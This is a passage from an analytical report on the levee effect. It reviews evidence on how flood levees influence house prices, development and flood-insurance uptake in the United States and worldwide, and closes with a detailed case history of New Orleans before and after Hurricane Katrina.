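Bradt and Aldy faced a different form of the selection problem. A Corps levee needs a feasibility study, a local partner to share the cost, and approval and money from Congress, whose members take a close interest in where levees go. A town with rising house prices may get through this process more easily because it has more property to protect and more tax revenue to spend. They therefore compared price changes behind the levee with those in other areas over the same period, which helps as long as prices in both would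 have followed the same path without the levee. Their estimates may also be too low, because approval takes a long time and buyers who expect a levee may pay more for a house years before construction starts.

It is hard to tell from house prices whether buyers understand the residual risk, because that understanding would change the price only slightly. For example, a $300,000 house with a 1 in 100 yearly chance of a flood that would destroy a fifth of its value has an average loss of $600 a year. A levee that cuts the chance to 1 in 500 saves $480 of that. At an interest rate of 5%, an informed buyer would pay $9,600 more for the house, or 3.2%. A buyer who believes the levee has removed the risk entirely would pay $12,000 more, or 4%. Both figures lie within the 3–4% range of the later estimates. To tell the two buyers apart, a researcher would need to know very precisely how much the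 levee reduced the risk at each house, and also who expected to pay for the damage.

Bradt and Aldy found evidence, which they describe as only suggestive, that households learn how a levee has changed the flood risk partly by living through a recent flood. This would mean that buyers are not fully informed.

Higher prices do not always bring more building. Ouazad and Kahn used census records from 1940 onwards to compare neighbourhoods on either side of the edge of leveed land. Prices rose in the leveed neighbourhoods relative to the others, but population density rose in some versions of the analysis and fell in others. Where land is full or planning rules are strict, a levee may only make existing homes more expensive. The two sides share a city and its job market, so this is a closer comparison than one between whole counties, but the neighbourhoods that later got levees had started with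 lower house values and lower densities. Shirai's leveed counties, by contrast, were more populous than the others. Officials seem to have favoured populous regions, but within those regions the levees often protected cheaper and emptier land, which had more room to grow with or without a levee.

Levees may also change who lives behind them. Ouazad and Kahn found that the share of Black residents fell in the protected neighbourhoods. Bradt and Aldy found signs that white and Asian households were more likely to move in after construction, while Black households were more likely to move to land where the levee had raised the risk. Newcomers may never have seen the river flood the district, so a community can lose its memory of floods even if everyone who lived through one still remembers it. A count of houses would not show this change.

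### Worldwide comparisons

Towns worldwide are expanding into flood zones, including towns with little protection. A study for the World Bank found this expansion in both villages and large cities, and named scarce land as one reason. Researchers who compare protected and unprotected floodplains worldwide therefore have to separate the effect of levees on development from this much broader trend.

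Two conference abstracts from the European Geosciences Union's meeting in May 2026 present such comparisons, but each gives its results in a paragraph or two, with too little detail for a reader to check them. *Mapping global floodplain development disparities highlights drivers underlying intensifying flood losses* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covers the years 2000 to 2020. Economic output per unit of land grew 4.51 times as fast in regions with protection against a 100-year flood or better as in regions with less than ten-year protection. Lan, Liu and colleagues attribute this to the levee effect, but they describe no method for ruling out the reverse. Growth may explain the protection, because countries and cities that are getting richer can afford better defences. Their population figures show the opposite pattern from output, with density on floodplains growing faster in poorer countries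 than in rich ones.

The other abstract, *New Insights Into Global Flood Hazard and Risk Considering Levees* (Zhao, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2026), reports results from a global river model run with and without levees. Over the past four decades, towns expanded much faster in protected areas than in unprotected ones. The levees also shielded a large part of the floodplain population and slowed the growth of flood exposure. But population growth offset most of this benefit, so the number of people affected by floods remains about as high as it was in earlier decades without levees.

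Settlement behind levees can speed up while the growth of exposure slows, because "exposure" has two meanings. Zhao and colleagues count the people whom the modelled floods reach with the levees in place. Studies of the levee effect usually count everyone whom a flood would reach if the levee failed. In the invented town, the first count fell after the levee went up, while the second quadrupled. Zhao and colleagues' finding therefore supports the view that levees can attract development and still protect more people than they endanger. The strength of that support depends on how realistic their levees are, and they had to estimate the properties of levees on rivers without regular measurements. Their model with no levees also cannot show where people would have lived if nobody had built any.

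### What the case studies add up to

*When risk reduction backfires* (Fusinato, Kobiyama and de Brito, 2026), another abstract from the same conference, reviews 56 case studies of the levee effect and the safe development paradox published between 2001 and November 2025. It classes 39 of them (69.6%) as giving conclusive evidence of the effect, through more building, less preparation or greater damage in rare floods. Only three (5.4%) reported that the effect was absent or had been reduced by something such as residents' preparation or existing policies. The remaining 14 fell into neither group.

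The ratio of 39 to 3 may overstate how common the effect is, because researchers may not submit negative results and editors may be less willing to publish them. Suppose that researchers examined 100 leveed towns and found the effect in exactly half. If they published every positive result but only one in ten of the negative ones, there would be 50 published studies for the effect and 5 against, so 91% would be positive. That is close to the 93% among the 42 studies on which Fusinato and colleagues could report a clear result. Nobody knows how many negative results are missing, so this example can't establish the true share, but it shows that the published ratio is compatible with a much less common effect.

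The choice of places has a similar influence. Researchers looking for a good case are more likely to think of a city that grew behind its levees and then flooded than a town whose levee held while its population shrank. Ding and colleagues' separate county records show how this choice could change the result, since a case study would confirm or contradict the effect depending on whether it covered one of the fast-growing counties or one of the slowing ones. A review of studies that set out to investigate the levee effect may also miss work like Shirai's, which treats levees as an investment and examines their effect on the local economy. Counting each study once also ignores the size of the effect, so a small increase in building in one town weighs as much as a national estimate.

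Fusinato and colleagues also object that many studies measured only exposure. This was true of 42.9% of the studies overall and 68.8% of those from 2024 and 2025. The reviewers argue that an increase in people or buildings in a protected area cannot confirm or refute the levee effect, because it does not show how people see the risk, how well they have prepared or how well they could cope.

A sound estimate of the extra houses, with a fair comparison group, is the right evidence for the claim that levees attract building, and it doesn't require information about residents' beliefs. The reviewers are concerned with a stricter claim, that protection raises risk by making people feel falsely safe. The objection is correct for that claim, because a count of buildings doesn't show whether the families living in them are well prepared or complacent.

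## Insurance records: levee accreditation and uninsured homes in the United States

Insurance records show whether households have flood policies each year, a kind of preparation that counts of houses do not measure. They may also help explain why people prepare less. When an American levee meets a federal standard, the government stops requiring flood insurance behind it and has usually also cut the price. A household may therefore drop its policy because it feels safe, because the price has changed, or because it no longer has to buy one.

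### The 100-year line and the duty to insure

Congress created the National Flood Insurance Program in 1968, about forty years after floods had driven private insurers out of the business. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) runs the program. A town that joins must require new buildings on its 100-year floodplain to stand at or above the height of the 100-year flood. In return, FEMA maps the town's flood hazard and makes insurance available to everyone there. These maps label the 100-year floodplain the Special Flood Hazard Area.

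Few people bought flood insurance at first, so in 1973 Congress made it compulsory for properties in the Special Flood Hazard Area that have federally backed mortgages, and lenders must enforce the requirement. Owners without a mortgage and everyone outside the area can go uninsured.

Government engineers originally used the 100-year flood as one way to explain flood danger. Congress adopted it to mark the land the programme would regulate, and people then came to treat it as a safety standard, according to the National Research Council's *Levees and the National Flood Insurance Program* (2013), a review FEMA commissioned from a committee of engineers, insurance specialists and others.

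When mapping began, towns and builders asked the programme to leave out land behind levees that could hold back a 100-year flood. It did so, and later began to require proof. Under section 65.10 of Title 44 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the levee's owner must submit evidence from a registered engineer or a federal agency that the levee will hold at least the 100-year flood. A river levee must normally stand three feet above the level of that flood, and the owner must have a maintenance plan. If FEMA accepts the evidence, it accredits the levee and revises the map. FEMA does not build, own or certify levees, according to its *U.S. Army Corps of Engineers* page.

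When a revised flood map takes a house behind a finished levee out of the Special Flood Hazard Area, the requirements change even though the levee and the river have not. The mortgage lender no longer has to require flood insurance, and new buildings next door no longer have to meet the federal minimum floor height. Until FEMA changed its pricing in 2021, the homeowners could also expect a cheaper policy. The new map puts the house in "Shaded Zone X", a label that FEMA also uses for other land with a moderate to low flood hazard.

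FEMA's *Reduce Your Risk*, a guide for people who work with communities near levees, warns that insurance now "becomes a choice rather than a requirement" and advises readers to recommend it anyway. It adds that more than 20% of all flood claims come from moderate-to-low hazard areas. That figure is a good reason not to assume that land outside high-hazard areas is safe, but it does not measure how often levees fail, because it includes land with no levee nearby.

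Local officials may give residents a more comforting message. When FEMA accredited levees at West Monroe, Louisiana, the mayor said the decision would save people a lot of money and called it "a great comfort to know that these levees are sound" (Insurance Journal, 2014).

### How the threshold works

Suppose three towns stand on land that would be in the 100-year floodplain without levees. Their levees are in good condition and differ only in the largest flood they can hold back.

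| Levee holds | Yearly chance of a larger flood | Chance over a 30-year mortgage | Duty to insure a mortgaged home |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95-year flood | 1.05% | 27% | Yes |
| 105-year flood | 0.95% | 25% | No |
| 500-year flood | 0.2% | 6% | No |

The first two towns face almost the same risk, but only the first has to insure. The second is exempt like the third, even though it faces nearly five times the third's yearly risk. The yearly chance of flooding also doesn't account for depth. A 100-year flood may be a few inches deep at the outer edge of an unprotected floodplain, where houses must be insured, while a slightly rarer flood could reach the eaves of houses on low ground behind a levee, where insurance isn't required.

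FEMA used to map land behind an unaccredited levee as if the levee did not exist. It therefore gave the first town no credit for keeping out the 20-year and 50-year floods. FEMA revised this procedure in 2013, but about 90% of California still relies on maps made before the change, according to the Stanford Woods Institute's *Levee accreditation and its links to insurance costs in California* (January 2026).

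The all-or-nothing rule gives towns a strong reason to build levees to the 100-year standard (a flood with a 1% chance of occurring in any year) and little reason to go beyond it. The National Research Council found that this incentive had made the 100-year flood the usual design standard for levees seeking accreditation, and had allowed new development where nobody had measured the risk of a catastrophe. A levee that barely meets the standard can later fall below it as the bank erodes or sinks, animals burrow into it, or floods become larger.

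### How many homes have insurance

The Army Corps of Engineers' national database listed 6,878 levees in 2023, which protected an average of 9.2 square miles each and about 63,000 square miles in total. FEMA had accredited only 17% of them, but accredited levees tend to protect cities, so they protect a larger share of people than that figure suggests. The Stanford Woods Institute reports that unaccredited levees in California outnumber accredited ones by about ten to one but protect a smaller share of people and property. Roughly 43% of Americans live in counties with levees, according to FEMA's *Community Officials* page, though many live on higher ground or on floodplains that no levee protects.

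The federal flood insurance programme had about 5 million policyholders in 2024, with nearly $1.3 trillion of coverage, according to Fabian, an economist who studies the programme. Bradt, Kousky and Wing (2021) calculated that only 3.9% of homes in the continental United States had a policy under it in 2019.

Many homes are uninsured even where their owners are required to insure them. The National Research Council reviewed studies that put the insured share of property in the Special Flood Hazard Area at 30–50%, and compliance among owners required to insure at 50–78%. It considered the lower figures in both ranges more likely. Price does not seem to fully explain this. Wagner (2021), in *Adaptation and Adverse Selection in Markets for Natural Disaster Insurance*, found that fewer than 60% of homeowners in high-risk zones bought insurance, although premiums covered only about two-thirds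 of the cost of insuring them.

A low rate of insurance behind a levee is weak evidence of the levee effect, because about half the owners on officially dangerous land also have no insurance, despite a legal duty to buy it and a subsidised price. Testing for the effect requires comparing the rate behind the levee with the share of the same households that would have had insurance without it.

### Building a levee and accrediting it

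The economist Carolyn Kousky studied flood insurance in the St. Louis area in papers published in 2010 (with Howard Kunreuther) and 2011. Fewer people bought insurance behind levees than in comparable flood-prone areas without them. The National Research Council, summarising the work, attributes the difference to residents seeing the land behind levees as safe. That may be right, but the purchases alone cannot establish it, because residents behind FEMA-accredited levees were also not required to buy insurance, and people behind levees might have bought less insurance even without them.

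Vinnakota (2024), in *Essays in the Economics of Natural Disasters*, used the delay between construction and accreditation to separate these causes. A finished levee lowers the flood risk immediately, but under the rules of the period, the premium and the duty to buy insurance generally stayed the same until FEMA accredited the levee, which could take years or never happen. A fall in insurance between the two dates would therefore be a response to the lower risk, or to what people believed about it. At accreditation, the lower premium should increase insurance and the end of the duty should reduce it, so any further change would combine both effects.

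The national levee database does not record when FEMA accredited each levee, so Vinnakota and her co-author, Anna Ziff, worked out the dates from FEMA's archived map revisions. They combined these with counts of insurance policies from 1980 to 2022. Using difference-in-differences, they compared places that had just received a levee with places that would receive one at least four years later. Every place in the study eventually got a levee, so the comparison leaves out towns that never built one. In the three years before construction, the share of insured homes followed similar trends in both groups.

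Across 165 levees, construction lowered the insured share by 1.6 percentage points from a starting level of 8%, a fall of one fifth. The margin of error runs from almost nothing to about 3 points. This estimate also includes the effect of any accreditation that soon followed, so Vinnakota fitted a second model to the 40 levees for which both dates were available. In simplified form,

change in insured share = *b*₁ once the levee stands + *b*₂ once FEMA accredits it.

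The estimates were −3.2 percentage points for *b*₁ and +2.4 for *b*₂. An insured share of 5.1% would therefore fall to 1.9% after construction and rise to 4.3% after accreditation, about 16% below its starting level.

The recovery is less certain than the initial fall. Both estimates are statistically significant only at the 10% level, a lenient standard. In *Levees*, an earlier version of the study, Vinnakota and Ziff (2023) estimated the recovery at 1.7 points, could not distinguish it from zero, and concluded that accreditation made no further difference. On her web page, *Research*, Vinnakota now reports that construction reduces the number of insured homes by 61% and removes $300 million of coverage, of which accreditation recovers $160 million. The large initial fall appears in every version, but the estimate for accreditation has changed enough to alter the conclusion.

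The study measures whole towns, including homes outside the protected area, so the change behind the levee itself could be larger. The 40 levees are also unusually strong. On average, each has about a 1 in 385 chance per year of facing a flood too large for it. People may respond less to a weaker levee.

In her thesis, Vinnakota overestimates the reduction in households' yearly insurance spending at $183,325 per mile of levee. She treats the 20% fall in insurance as a fall of 20 percentage points, which is impossible when only 8% of homes had insurance to begin with. With the 1.6-point fall she measured, the same calculation gives about $19,000.

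### Why people drop their policies

The fall after construction came while the duty was still in force and before any change in price, so neither can explain it. That leaves the levee itself as the explanation, and even a well-informed household might drop its policy at this point.

Suppose a house has a 1 in 50 chance each year of a flood that would do $60,000 of damage. The average loss is $1,200 a year, so insurance at $1,100 is a good buy. A new levee cuts the chance to 1 in 500 and the average loss to $120, but the premium stays at $1,100 until FEMA accredits the levee. Many sensible households would cancel. If accreditation then lowered the premium to $150, many would buy again, but a household that believed the levee had ended all risk would not buy at any price.

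The fall and recovery in Vinnakota's second model fit the well-informed household better. They also suggest that the end of the duty matters less than the price, since insurance rose just as the duty ended. Vinnakota draws this conclusion, which is plausible because lenders often fail to enforce the duty, so ending it has less effect.

The measured fall in price, however, looks too small to have caused such a recovery. After accreditation, the average premium people paid fell by about $100 from $1,096, or 9%, while the insured share more than doubled from its low point. This mismatch may be partly because the average includes homes outside the protected area, whose prices did not change. Publicity could also have contributed. FEMA supplies local officials with a letter to residents and talking points for a newly accredited levee, which may have reminded some people to buy insurance.

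Some of the fall in coverage after construction may also have happened without much deliberation. American households keep a flood policy for a median of only two to four years, according to research cited by the National Research Council, so coverage can shrink quickly if policies lapse at the usual rate and fewer new residents take one out. Researchers cannot tell from policy counts whether a resident cancelled after weighing the risk or a newcomer never thought about it. To find out which is more common, they would need to ask people what they believe.

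### When a levee loses accreditation

Losing accreditation reverses the legal changes, but the levee itself stays the same. The duty to buy flood insurance returns and, before 2021, the price of that insurance also rose sharply. If the duty is the main influence, more owners with mortgages should buy insurance. If price is the main influence, owners without mortgages should drop their policies. People might also feel less safe, because a levee often loses accreditation after news that it has a defect.

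After FEMA began modernising its flood maps in 2003, it found that it could not be sure many levees labelled as meeting the 100-year standard met it. Communities protested that they would have to pay as much for insurance as places with no levee, and members of Congress pressed FEMA to stop ignoring weaker levees. Insurance Journal (2019) reported a later case in which the Army Corps of Engineers found that a levee needed tens of millions of dollars of work against seepage. A critic of the new map warned that owners might have to sell homes with "a flood insurance payment that's as much as the house payment".

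Such cases show how much money depends on accreditation, but they lack the before-and-after policy counts needed to test why people insure. They are also uncommon in Vinnakota's data. About 8% of the 99 levees in her main accreditation sample had lost their accreditation by 2023. Research from the Stanford Woods Institute estimates that from 2009 to 2020, Californians behind unaccredited levees paid about twice the premiums they would have paid if FEMA had accredited those levees.

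### Pricing without the line

In 2013, the National Research Council advised FEMA to replace the single threshold with an estimate of each property's risk. The estimate would combine the likely size of floods, the chance that the levee fails at each water level, the depth of the resulting flood and the damage to the building. Insurance prices would then reflect the partial protection from a weak levee and the remaining risk behind a strong one. The committee also wanted maps to label land behind accredited levees separately, and FEMA to check that those levees stayed in good condition.

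The report nevertheless concluded that there was "no sound reason" at the time to require insurance behind accredited levees. It noted that compliance with the existing insurance requirement was poor, nobody had properly measured the risk behind many levees, and extending the requirement would affect many buildings. It advised FEMA to reconsider the requirement everywhere once risk-based prices were well established. It also acknowledged that the exemption encourages people to think of leveed land as safe.

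In 2021 FEMA introduced Risk Rating 2.0, which sets flood insurance premiums using features of each property, including its relation to a levee. The Stanford Woods Institute found that this is narrowing the gap in premiums between homes behind accredited and unaccredited levees. But FEMA's flood maps still determine where the duty to buy insurance and the federal building rules apply.

More accurate prices have not led to wider coverage. Economists led by Jesse Gourevitch found that premium increases under Risk Rating 2.0 substantially reduced the number of households with federal policies, according to the Environmental Defense Fund, where he works. The declines were particularly large in lower-income communities. The finding covers the whole programme, so it does not show what happened behind levees, where some premiums fell. It does support the view that people respond to price, even when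 a higher price reflects the danger more accurately.

If Vinnakota is right that lower premiums brought people back after accreditation, the reform should weaken that recovery, because prices now depend less on the map. The end of the duty would still reduce insurance, with less to offset it. Changes in insurance after accreditation would therefore show the duty's effect more clearly under the new prices.

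GEI Consultants' *How Levee Owners and Floodplain Managers can Navigate the NFIP Levee Accreditation* (February 2026), an engineering firm's guide for levee owners, warns that whole neighbourhoods can be mapped as high-risk, with compulsory insurance, if their levee is not accredited. GEI Consultants report that FEMA now accepts an analysis of a levee's risk in place of some of the fixed engineering tests. Owners can use this newer method to gain accreditation, but a levee is still either accredited or not.

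### Paying for the levee and the insurance

Opponents of a duty to insure behind good levees argue that owners there have already paid for protection. Many pay taxes to a local levee district, sometimes for decades, and would then have to buy insurance against the flood that the levee was supposed to stop. The day after the National Research Council published its report, Senators Mark Pryor of Arkansas and Thad Cochran of Mississippi welcomed it in *New Study Validates No Need for Mandatory Flood Insurance Behind Healthy Levees* (2013) as support for their efforts to keep the exemption. But the committee had based its advice on poor compliance and uncertain estimates of risk, not on a finding that the remaining risk was too small to insure.

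Whether owners would pay twice depends on how FEMA sets the premium. In the invented town, the levee cuts the average loss on a $300,000 house from $15,000 a year to $1,500. A premium of $1,500 would cover only the floods that the levee does not stop, so the owner would keep the full benefit of the $13,500 reduction. If the premium ignored the levee's strength, an owner behind a 500-year levee would pay too much. That objection to a duty was serious under the broad price zones of 2013 and is weaker under prices that vary with the property.

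Some owners would still prefer to save the $1,500 and take the risk. Their choice also affects taxpayers, who share the loss by funding disaster relief and backing many of the mortgages. The 1973 duty was meant to limit this cost to the government. Taxpayers elsewhere also helped pay for many of the larger levees.

A requirement to buy fairly priced flood insurance is therefore easier to defend than the complaint about paying twice suggests, though poorer households might need help with the premium. The requirement would also need better enforcement. If owners behind levees complied at the lower rate in the National Research Council's review, half of those required to buy insurance would still have none.

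## A case history: New Orleans before and after Hurricane Katrina

New Orleans is the best-known example of the levee effect. Floodwalls there failed during Hurricane Katrina on 29 August 2005, and water covered about 80% of the city. Burby had this disaster in mind when he named the safe development paradox. The example is complicated because some of the walls collapsed at water levels they were designed to withstand.

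### Three centuries of levees

Before Katrina, about half of New Orleans's population lived below sea level, in a bowl between the high banks of the Mississippi and the levees along Lake Pontchartrain. *Reconstruction of New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina* (Kates, Colten and colleagues, 2007) counts 27 major floods and hurricane disasters in the city's 288 years, or about one every 11 years. After each one the city rebuilt, often expanded, and often raised its levees. For a long time builders made the levees one foot higher than the last flood's high-water mark, so a slightly larger flood could run over the top.

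In the twentieth century, better drainage let people move off the higher ground near the river and towards the wetlands beside the lake.

| Hurricane | Reported damage | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1915 | About 25,000 buildings damaged | A levee district, a 9-foot seawall and lakeside suburbs |
| 1947 | Severe damage in the new suburbs | Further suburban growth after the war |
| Betsy, 1965 | 27,000 houses destroyed, over 300,000 people displaced | New levees that doubled the protected area |
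| Katrina, 2005 | Over 78,000 homes in the city destroyed or severely damaged | Levees rebuilt and strengthened |

Kates and colleagues argue that societies reduce the harm from fairly frequent events (at least once a century) and in doing so may become more vulnerable to rarer ones. They compare this to putting out every small forest fire, which lets dead wood build up and feed the fire that eventually escapes. Similarly, as New Orleans protected itself from smaller floods, people built more houses on low ground.

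The table fits Kates and colleagues' argument but is weak evidence for it. The damage figures count different things, and any growing city has more to lose in each new flood. A list of disasters also leaves out the floods that the levees stopped. Kates and colleagues accept that stronger levees and two floodways appear to have made the city safer from the river.

### Betsy and the federal project

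The Army Corps of Engineers finished its plan for the federal levees in its *Interim Survey Report, Lake Pontchartrain, Louisiana and Vicinity* (1962). This was three years before Betsy struck in September 1965, although the levees are often described as a response to that storm. The plan went to Congress on 6 July 1965 with the Department of the Army's *Lake Pontchartrain and Vicinity, Louisiana* (1965). Congress approved the project on 27 October, the month after Betsy, according to the Army Corps of Engineers' *Data for Testifying Officers on FY 1994 Civil Works Budget* (1993).

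The Corps planned barriers to keep storm surges out of the lake and levees in front of "developed or potentially developable areas". One new levee would protect New Orleans East, much of which was still wetland. The Corps expected the metropolitan area to keep growing rapidly despite recent hurricane damage, so it did not think that growth depended on the project.

The design storm was the most severe hurricane that the Corps considered reasonably characteristic of the region. The Corps expected such a storm once in 200 to 300 years, according to *Army Corps of Engineers* (2005), testimony by GAO, Congress's audit agency. At that rate, the chance of at least one during a 30-year mortgage is 10–14%. The Corps originally hoped to finish the project in 1978 for $85 million. By early 2005, it had replaced the planned barriers with higher levees along the lake. After lawsuits, local opposition,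 design changes and inflation, it then expected to finish in 2015 for $738 million.

Houses were built before the levees were finished. In Environmental Defense's *Katrina's Costly Wake* (2006), four campaign groups reported that most of the buildings in New Orleans East had not existed when Hurricane Betsy struck. They accused the Corps of extending levees into empty wetland specifically to encourage development. In 1978 Bob Livingston, a Louisiana congressman, asked why the Corps did not first finish the levees around places where people already lived.

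New Orleans East is stronger evidence that levees attract development than most growth on ordinary floodplains, because builders could hardly have put suburbs on that wetland without drainage and some protection. But the population of the city as a whole fell by about 30%, from 627,525 in 1960 to 437,186 in 2005. Within the city limits, the project therefore coincided with housing spreading onto lower land while the population declined. Some of those who left had moved to suburbs in neighbouring parishes (Louisiana's counties), and the project protected many of these suburbs too.

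### How much of the benefit came from future building

Kates and colleagues write that planners used the expected benefits of new development to justify the project. The campaign groups similarly say that the Army Corps of Engineers relied heavily on the higher value of drained land. The Corps' *Data for Testifying Officers on FY 1985 Civil Works Budget* (1983) allows a partial check of these claims.

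The Corps had most recently told Congress that the project's benefits were $356.3 million a year. Only $15.1 million of this, about 4%, came from "intensification", the gain from putting protected land to more valuable use. The Corps then revised its method, which cut the intensification benefit to zero and the total to $196.3 million. In the 1967 estimate, when construction funding began, benefits other than flood control made up less than 1% of the total.

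These small shares may understate the role of future development, because the Corps also counted flood damage prevented, and its figures do not separate damage to existing buildings from damage to buildings it expected later. Of the 151,580 acres due to receive essentially complete protection, only 30% were urban in 1983, and nearly half were woodland, swamp or marsh. Future development could have accounted for 4% of the $356.3 million or much more. If half of the prevented damage had been to future buildings, the share would have been just over half.

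The Corps dropped the intensification benefit, arguing that little nearby land had a much lower risk of hurricane flooding and that the pattern of development gave little evidence of such a benefit. As in the invented town, a levee saves much more if people would have built on the flood-prone land anyway.

### The flood of 29 August 2005

As many as a million people may have left the metropolitan area on 27 and 28 August, but about a quarter of the city's residents could not or chose not to leave. Katrina brought severe but not catastrophic winds and up to 14 inches of rain, which overwhelmed the pumps. Within hours, floodwalls failed along the 17th Street, London Avenue and Inner Harbor Navigation canals. The water was up to five metres deep, and draining the city took six weeks.

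*Planning, Plans, and People* (Nelson, Ehrenfeucht and Laska, 2007) reports that more than 100,000 homes flooded. Kates and colleagues estimate that 1,570 Louisiana residents died, most of them from New Orleans. They estimate the cost in the city at $40–50 billion, of which $20–22 billion was direct property loss and most of the rest was emergency assistance.

### Burby's two paradoxes

Burby (2006), in *Hurricane Katrina and the Paradoxes of Government Disaster Policy*, blamed both federal and local government for losses on this scale. He argued that federal protection had substantially increased the potential for catastrophic losses, an example of the safe development paradox. Under what he called the local government paradox, local officials pay too little attention to policies that would limit the harm from disasters, even though the residents they represent suffer most of it.

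The way governments share the costs helps to explain the second paradox. Federal taxpayers covered 70% of the cost of the New Orleans project and much of the relief after Katrina. A new suburb raises tax revenue for a city within a few years, but a flood may come decades after the officials who approved the suburb have left office. A council that restricts building gives up that revenue, while much of the savings goes to taxpayers elsewhere.

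The 1962 plan did little to counter this incentive. It mentioned zoning and building codes as extra steps that local bodies could take at their own expense. Its conditions for federal help protected the ponds that stored rainwater, but also required local bodies to provide the drainage and pumps needed for "reclamation and development of the protected areas". White had complained in 1945 that Congress attached no limits on building to its flood projects, and the 1962 conditions went further by supporting building.

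Burby thought that modest changes to federal law could push local governments to plan for hazards. He also wanted the National Flood Insurance Program to insure whole communities instead of individuals, which he thought would reduce losses more reliably. If a community's premium reflected its risk, a council that allowed more houses on low ground would pay a higher premium from its own budget.

### Walls that failed early

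Burby's account explains why so much property was exposed to flooding, but engineering faults also helped the water get in. The Corps commissioned two outside specialists, Woolley and Shabman, to write a history of the project's decisions, *Decision-Making Chronology for the Lake Pontchartrain & Vicinity Hurricane Protection Project* (2008). Drawing on the official engineering inquiry, they report that most breaches followed overtopping, but that in four places the walls collapsed before the water reached the top. One of these breaches was on the 17th Street Canal, two were on the London Avenue Canal and one was on the Inner Harbor Navigation Canal.

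The soil beneath the walls was weaker than the designers had assumed. In a review quoted by the campaign groups, the American Society of Civil Engineers found that the designers had not allowed for the clay being weaker under the sides of the levee than under its centre, or for a water-filled gap on the flood side of the wall. An independent team of engineers also blamed soil defects for at least three of the failures.

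Cost influenced the design. After a load test in the 1980s, the Corps decided that it could drive the steel sheets supporting the walls less deeply into the ground, which saved a great deal of money. Woolley and Shabman found no sign that its engineers thought shallower sheets would make the walls less reliable, or that anyone had considered the change together with the decision to line the city's drainage canals with walls.

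The Corps had preferred gates at the mouths of two of these canals. Local agencies chose walls, as the Congressional Research Service's *Protecting New Orleans* notes. They wanted to keep pumping rainwater into the lake during storms and to get federal help with work they were already planning. Congress ordered the Corps to build the walls and pay 70% of the cost. The decision exposed many more miles of wall to a surge, so any weak spot mattered more.

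Many levees were also too low. The Corps had measured their height from a reference level that it mistook for local sea level. In 1985 it chose not to adopt new survey marks that accounted for twenty years of sinking ground, because changing only the unfinished sections would have made protection uneven. It also did not update the design heights after 1968, although later storm records indicated that worse hurricanes were possible.

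By the early to mid-1990s, staff at the Corps's New Orleans office knew in general terms that the finished project would not provide the protection Congress had authorised. Woolley and Shabman found no record that the staff formally told Congress, the Corps's headquarters or the project's local partners this before 2005. They suggest that sharing the information might have changed decisions about building and evacuation, even if nobody had raised the levees.

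A shipping canal, the Mississippi River Gulf Outlet, may have made the surge worse. According to modelling by Hassan Mashriqui of Louisiana State University, which the campaign groups cite, the canal acted as a funnel, raising the initial surge by three to five feet and speeding it up. This is one researcher's estimate, but the effect would not have depended on how many houses stood behind the levees.

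### What the levee effect explains

The levee effect is a good explanation for much of the property loss in New Orleans East, where most of the houses were built after the project began. It explains less of the loss in the older parts of the city, where people had settled behind earlier levees or on higher ground. It cannot explain why floodwalls failed when the water was below the level they were designed to withstand.

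These causes multiply each other's effects, so nobody can divide the total loss neatly between them. Suppose the levee effect doubled the number of houses in the flooded area, and faulty walls doubled the share of those houses that flooded. The loss is then four times what it would have been without either. Removing either cause alone would halve the loss, so each seems to account for half of it, but removing both would cut it by only three quarters.

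A hidden fault can also mean that a levee increases average losses instead of reducing them. If badly built walls had made the true yearly chance of a flood in the invented town 1 in 50 instead of 1 in 200, the town would have lost an average of 8 of its 400 houses a year, compared with 5 before the levee. At any yearly chance above 1 in 80, it would have lost more houses on average than before the levee.

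Woolley and Shabman doubt that the project would have prevented much of the flooding even if it had been built and maintained as intended. But the campaign groups cite an estimate that up to 92% of the water in some parts of the city came through breaches. Both claims could be true, because many of the breaches began when water overtopped the levees, and it might also have overtopped sound levees of the intended height.

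The faults also make it hard to blame residents for complacency. A careful buyer who looked up the design standard would have read that the levees could withstand a storm expected once in 200 to 300 years, and would have underestimated the risk because that information was wrong. Many homes in the city also had flood insurance, so not all residents were relying on the levees alone. Kates and colleagues expected insurance payments and federal grants together to cover a significant part of the rebuilding, though not enough of it.

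A more direct explanation for most of the deaths is that the people in greatest danger had not left. Before the storm, scientists and journalists had warned that about 130,000 residents had no vehicle, could not leave home, or were in hospitals and care homes. Most of the dead were old or infirm. Transport and shelter for these people could have saved many lives without changing the levees or the houses behind them.

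Race and poverty explain less about the deaths than news coverage at the time suggested. African Americans made up a little over half of those who died in the flood, compared with 68% of the city's residents. Race mattered more for damage to homes. African Americans made up 75% of the population in damaged areas and 46% in areas with little or no flooding, while poor people made up 29% and 25%, respectively. Poorer residents also found it harder to get out, return and rebuild.

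### The rebuilt system

In January 2006 a commission appointed by the mayor proposed a smaller city. Its plan would halt building permits in flooded areas for four months and turn some of the worst-affected land into parks. The local newspaper printed a map with large green dots over possible parks, and many residents took it to mean that they would lose their neighbourhoods. The mayor and council rejected the plan and allowed rebuilding everywhere.

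That outcome resembles Burby's local government paradox, but Nelson and colleagues give a different reason for it. Residents, particularly African Americans, distrusted the commission and feared that a smaller city would exclude them. The plan included little to help them return to safer districts. Officials who might have been willing to limit building could not do so without voters' trust.

Within ten months of the storm, the city had issued more than 38,000 rebuilding permits. Many owners had persuaded officials to lower their damage estimates to below 50%, the level at which owners had to elevate their houses. By July 2007 the population had recovered to about 300,000. Most of this growth came from people returning to existing neighbourhoods, so it is not evidence that the repaired levees attracted new residents.

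The Army Corps of Engineers had by then spent $4.5 billion on restoring the levees roughly to their earlier authorised height, with better soil, firmer foundations for the walls, and armour to help them survive overtopping. It also put gates on three canals, and later set a new standard of protection against a storm surge with a 1% chance of occurring in any year. Its *Individual Environmental Report #4* applies this 100-year standard to the lakefront in Orleans Parish, with levees and walls at least 16 feet high.

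The new defences may protect the city better than the old ones did, even though their nominal standard is lower. The old standard was based on a storm expected once in 200 to 300 years, but that estimate came from outdated storm records, and the walls built to meet it were weaker and often lower than planned.

The 1% standard reflects insurance rules more than the consequences of another flood. The Waterways Journal's *Corps Releases General Re-evaluation Reports For NOLA-Area Levee Lifts* reports that the region needs this level of protection to qualify for the federal flood insurance programme. At this level, FEMA can also accredit a levee, which ends the requirement to insure property behind it.

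The levees will not stay at that standard without further work, because they and the ground beneath them are sinking. The Corps has recommended raising 50 miles of levee, rebuilding one mile of floodwall and adding 2.2 miles of floodwall over more than 50 years, at a cost of $1.1 billion. Congress and local governments will have to keep funding this work through decades when there may be no flood. Before Katrina, federal funding for the original project had fallen from $15–20 million a year to $5–7 million, even though the Corps had reported that several levees had settled and needed raising.

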